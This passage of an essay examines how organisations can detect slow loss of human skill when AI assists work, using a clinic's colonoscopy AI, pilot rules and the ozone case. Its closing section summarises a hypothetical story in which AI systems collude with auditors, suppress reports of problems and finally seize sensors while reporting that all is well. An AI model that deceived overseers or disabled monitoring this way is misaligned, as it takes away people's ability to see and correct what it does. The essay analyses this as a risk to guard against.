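| Live, 3-point fall, starting rate estimated from an equal sample | 4,550 before adoption and 4,550 after | 273 |
| Live, 6-point fall, starting rate known | 550 procedures | 33 |
| Recorded, equivalent of a 3-point fall | 820 viewings | None |

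The live audit looks hard to justify if the clinic needs the skill only for rare outages. If the AI is off for 100 examinations in 10,000, the fall from 28% to 22% means six fewer findings, and the clinic would give up 138 findings to learn about half of that fall. The audit is easier to justify if the clinic might lose the AI for months, or if doctors need the skill to catch its mistakes. Live sessions also give the doctors practice, so the clinic would be giving up some of those findings to prevent the decline, not just to measure it.

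Testing doctors on recordings is much cheaper, but it covers fewer skills, because a doctor watching a video doesn't steer the camera or decide where to look. She also knows she is being tested. If the Polish doctors did worse because they had stopped trying as hard, as their results suggest, they might return to full effort for a test and show no loss. The calculation also treats every viewing as independent, but one weak doctor or one very hard recording affects many viewings, so a real test would have to be somewhat larger. The 70% is a guess unless the doctors took the same test before the AI arrived.

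A clinic that missed that chance might still have old videos. Experts could count the visible lesions that doctors overlooked in them, then do the same for new videos made with the AI off. This would rebuild part of the lost baseline, though experts could not count lesions that the camera never showed.

The tool could also run silently and show each mark only after a few seconds. The clinic could then record, in every examination, which lesions the doctor noticed before the mark appeared, and the patient would still benefit from the AI. But doctors might search less carefully because they know help is coming, so they could score lower than they would with the AI off. The supplier would also have to build the feature, and has little reason to unless its customers ask for it.

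### What pilots have to practise

Aviation authorities have been asking pilots to practise without automation for longer than most other authorities have asked this of people in their fields. US rules require airline pilots to fly certain manoeuvres, such as very slow flight, by hand in a simulator. The rules also bar a pilot from carrying passengers unless she has made three take-offs and three landings in the past 90 days.

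Aviation authorities rely mostly on advice to encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights. Werfelman (2017) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly manually when circumstances allow. In a newer alert, the FAA (2022) recommended that airlines include this in their policies, training and proficiency checks. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) gives longer guidance, also as recommended practice. The European regulator, EASA, states on its bulletin about manual flying that "Recommendations are not mandatory."

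Such advice leaves the decision with the airline, which may prefer the autopilot because it flies more smoothly and predictably. FAA's *SAFO Survey for Training* describes a plan to ask airlines what they had done about the 2017 alert, with 324 responses expected. Such a survey can show which policies airlines adopted, but not whether their pilots became better at flying by hand.

Practice may also go to the wrong skill. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that automation weakens pilots' awareness more than their handling of the aircraft (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*). Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, reports that handling held up even among pilots who said they seldom practised it. Sixteen pilots is a small sample, but the finding suggests that a rule counting landings could protect the skill least in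 danger. At the clinic, unaided sessions would need to include the lesions the AI tends to miss, since its doctors have to catch those.

### Triggers, expiry dates and owners

A trigger on cumulative loss has to balance delay against false alarms. Suppose the clinic does 100 unaided procedures a month and promises a formal review if the average rate for the past year is more than 3 points below the original 28%. If the doctors' skill never changed, a yearly check would trigger a review by chance about once in 100 years. With the real decline of 0.25 points a month, the average should fall below the limit in about month 18, when the true rate is 23.5%.

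A limit of 1.5 points would bring the review forward to about month 12, when the true rate is 25%. But it would produce a false alarm in about one year out of eight. Either limit may be reasonable. The clinic has to choose before the results come in, because a manager who has just seen a fall of 2.9 points can easily argue for a limit of 4.

An expiry date forces a decision even if no measurement has changed. The pilots' 90-day rule is one example. The clinic could have its permission to use the AI lapse every year unless a named person renewed it. Before renewing, that person would compare the latest unaided result with the original 28%, as well as considering the benefit of one more year.

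The clinic also has to be able to let the permission lapse. If it lapsed in month 24, the detection rate would immediately drop from 34% to 22%, so a responsible owner would renew it and promise to look into the problem. An expiry date is more credible if the first one comes early, while the doctors' unaided rate is still close to 28%, and if a lapse leads to a period of unaided sessions instead of a complete shutdown.

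### Two proposals from 2026

Ehsan and colleagues developed a set of warning signs and responses with the cancer specialists they followed for a year. The signs include approving plans almost instantly, accepting AI-written code without an edit, and making decisions without writing down a reason. One doctor made it a rule to review the next case with the AI off if she had approved three in a row without thinking. Other responses include requiring a second person's confirmation, holding regular manual drills, and spending some of the time the AI saves on practice.

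Some staff had already invented their own exercises. One ran at least one plan a week without the AI. Another organised a weekly bet where colleagues predicted the AI's output before running it, and the closest guess won a free coffee. The bet is a good small test because it makes people think before they see the answer and costs almost nothing.

Ehsan and colleagues assessed their proposals in two workshops, one with seven people from radiation oncology and the other with ten from software development. The participants invented a scenario, applied the proposals to it and discussed what might improve. They found the ideas useful, but nobody measured whether the drills preserved any skill or whether instant approvals predicted its loss. The warning signs are also easy to hide, since a reviewer who knows that the system counts instant approvals can wait 30 seconds before clicking. The participants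 worried that the drills would become routine, which one engineer said would defeat their purpose.

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a scoring system for organisations to use before they automate a role. The expected net benefit must first be at least 15%. The organisation then scores four risks from 0 to 1: loss of unwritten knowledge, loss of resilience, exposure to regulation and loss of trust. A score of 0.70 or more on any of them rules out full automation. So does a weighted average of 0.60 or more, a rule meant for roles with several moderate risks but no acute one.

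To catch small decisions that add up, the protocol also calculates the share of working time in a whole process taken up by automated steps, and gives a warning at 80%. But it gives no warning if regulation requires a human at any step. A process with 99 minutes of automated work and one minute of compulsory human approval would raise no warning, even though the approver may have stopped reading what they approve.

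The clinic would score zero on this measure of accumulated automation because the measure counts only fully automated steps, and the clinic's doctors still make every decision. The protocol classes this arrangement as "augment", yet the doctors lose their skill under it. The protocol prescribes "gradual knowledge capture" for such roles, but it does not require a test of what people can do without the AI.

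The protocol's treatment of time is more promising. It projects each risk one, three and five years ahead and schedules a new decision for the first of those dates at which the outcome would change. In one example, a regulatory risk of 0.62 rises by 0.05 a year, so the new decision falls due after three years, when the risk reaches 0.77. But the risk passes 0.70 after 1.6 years, so the organisation would have to rely on the protocol's separate quarterly checks from then until the new decision.

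Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence so far. Experts at the Santander AI Lab chose the weights and limits, and the examples are stylised roles, such as invoice entry and architecture review. A comparison with past automation decisions is under way but has no results yet. The protocol shows that an organisation can write slow losses into a decision procedure, but not yet that the procedure leads to better decisions.

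### The ozone layer

Governments have responded to a slow harm on a global scale at least once. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. The British Antarctic Survey had been measuring this ozone at its Halley station since the 1950s. In 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported in *Nature* that the October average had fallen from around 300 units to about 200. They could see the loss because they had almost thirty years of readings from one place.

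A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values. The software that processed its data flagged them as possible errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them when the British paper came out. Filters like this are useful when an instrument fails, but they can delay the discovery of a real change that nobody expected.

In 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were causing most of the damage to the ozone layer. CFC production later fell steeply. A UN-backed assessment in 2022 projected that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level around 2066. Since 1990 the treaty has required members to reassess their controls at least every four years, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

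The ozone case had advantages that the clinic lacks. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had explained in 1974 how CFCs could destroy ozone, so people knew what to look for and whom to blame. Fairly few companies made the chemicals, and substitutes were feasible. The loss had built up over about a decade, but it came to look like a single event because newspapers could print a satellite map with a hole in it. A chart of doctors' unaided detection rates is unlikely to affect people the same way.

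### Can people measure anything important once they have named it?

For skill, the problem is largely an incomplete list of what to measure. Once someone names the skill, people can find a way to measure it and then track it with ordinary monitoring. The clinic needs only a few hundred recordings to test a skill that its dashboard ignores, and the main obstacles are cost and willingness. Google similarly named ad blindness and then measured it. Some readers will think the same approach works for every unmeasured good.

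It is less convincing for understanding and deserved trust, which need a competent judge and a separate check on how much trust is deserved. Even for skill, measurement changes how people behave. A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave an example from online platforms. If people who are active after seven days tend to be active after sixty, a team can raise the seven-day figure by notifying everyone on the seventh day, but the figure then no longer predicts activity at sixty days.

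The clinic's recordings could fail in the same way if doctors remember them. Suppose the doctors' true rate on lesions has fallen from 70% to 62.5%, but they remember one recording in five from earlier sessions and get all of those right. Their score would be 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 70%, so the results would not show the loss. New recordings would prevent this, but they might be harder or easier than the old ones. Even if nobody's pay depended on the scores, managers would have a reason to hope for good ones if they needed the scores to renew the AI's permission.

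Monitoring more skills produces more false alarms. If a hospital monitored 50 separate skills with the tighter of the two limits above, and none of them was declining, it could still expect about six alarms a year. After a few years of investigating false alarms, staff would probably take them less seriously. The hospital could set looser limits, but then it would discover real losses later.

Monitoring can also miss goods that nobody has named. When manufacturers introduced CFCs around 1930, the chemicals were a clear improvement by the safety standards of the time because, unlike several older refrigerants, they were neither poisonous nor flammable. Nobody tested their effect on ozone for more than forty years because nobody had a reason to suspect one. Scientists had the Halley readings in the 1980s because they had started taking them for other purposes.

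An organisation can prepare for this to some extent by keeping raw material that people can examine later, such as videos and written reasons, as well as the monthly figures. A holdout group also helps, because someone who thinks of a new question in five years can compare the two groups on it, provided the holdout group still exists. The other remedies in the table require someone to have named the good beforehand.

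### Whether AI will notice the loss for people

AI could make much of this monitoring cheaper. It could score every recording at the clinic, or ask a bookkeeper why cash was short in March and judge her answer. It could also search the holdout group's records for differences nobody had thought to look for. Anthropic's researchers have already used AI to look for signs of disempowerment in more conversations than any team could read. If AI systems are loyal to their users, as Ryan Greenblatt thinks they might be, they could also warn people of slow losses without being asked.

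Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes how such help might still fail. In its imagined future, AI systems come to run factories, investments and armies. People can no longer follow how any of this works, so they judge it by results. Some early results turn out to be false. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a fraud, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report output that brings in no revenue. People respond sensibly by penalising any result later found to be fraudulent, auditing the auditors and installing so many cameras that corrupting one achieves nothing.

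These measures work for a long time and fix the failures that people can recognise, but they also train the AI systems to prevent any report of trouble. As long as people understand what the reports describe, preventing reports is much the same as preventing trouble. As the machinery outgrows their understanding, the systems can increasingly prevent the reports without preventing the trouble. People can improve the sensors only by anticipating new kinds of problems, which they do slowly.

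They also have AI watchdogs, trained to point out dangers. At first the warnings lead to real changes. Later, people can't tell true alarms from false ones, because the watchdogs are trained to find frightening stories and can always find another. Sceptical auditors always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms a person would understand, while ordinary auditors report none. People grow numb to the warnings. Eventually the machines seize or destroy the sensors, and the reports continue to show that everything is perfect.

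Christiano's story is not his main forecast, because in it the technical problem is harder than he expected, society handles it more competently and the outcome is worse. He placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He also thought the danger would be much smaller if the change took far longer than the three years or so he had in mind, because people would have time to solve the problems. The ending requires powerful AI systems whose overriding aim is clean reports. A program that scores colonoscopy videos has no such aim, so it poses little danger of this kind to the clinic.

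People may start to ignore an AI's warnings after too many false ones. This problem is more relevant to ordinary workplaces because it can arise without a hostile AI. Suppose an AI examines 1,000 possible slow losses across a health system, of which 10 are real. If it flags 90% of the real ones and 10% of the others, it produces 9 true warnings and 99 false ones. Someone has to investigate all 108, and a better AI would help only if people could find out that it was better.

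Most importantly, people need to be able to check a warning without depending on the system that gave it. If an AI warned the clinic that its doctors were losing their skill, the clinic could give them the recorded test and compare the scores with the old ones. If the AI reported that all was well, the clinic could check that with the same test. But someone has to establish which recordings contain a lesion, and if the clinic leaves that to the AI, the test can't show whether doctors find the lesions the AI misses. The clinic would need to keep at least a few people who can find lesions without the AI.
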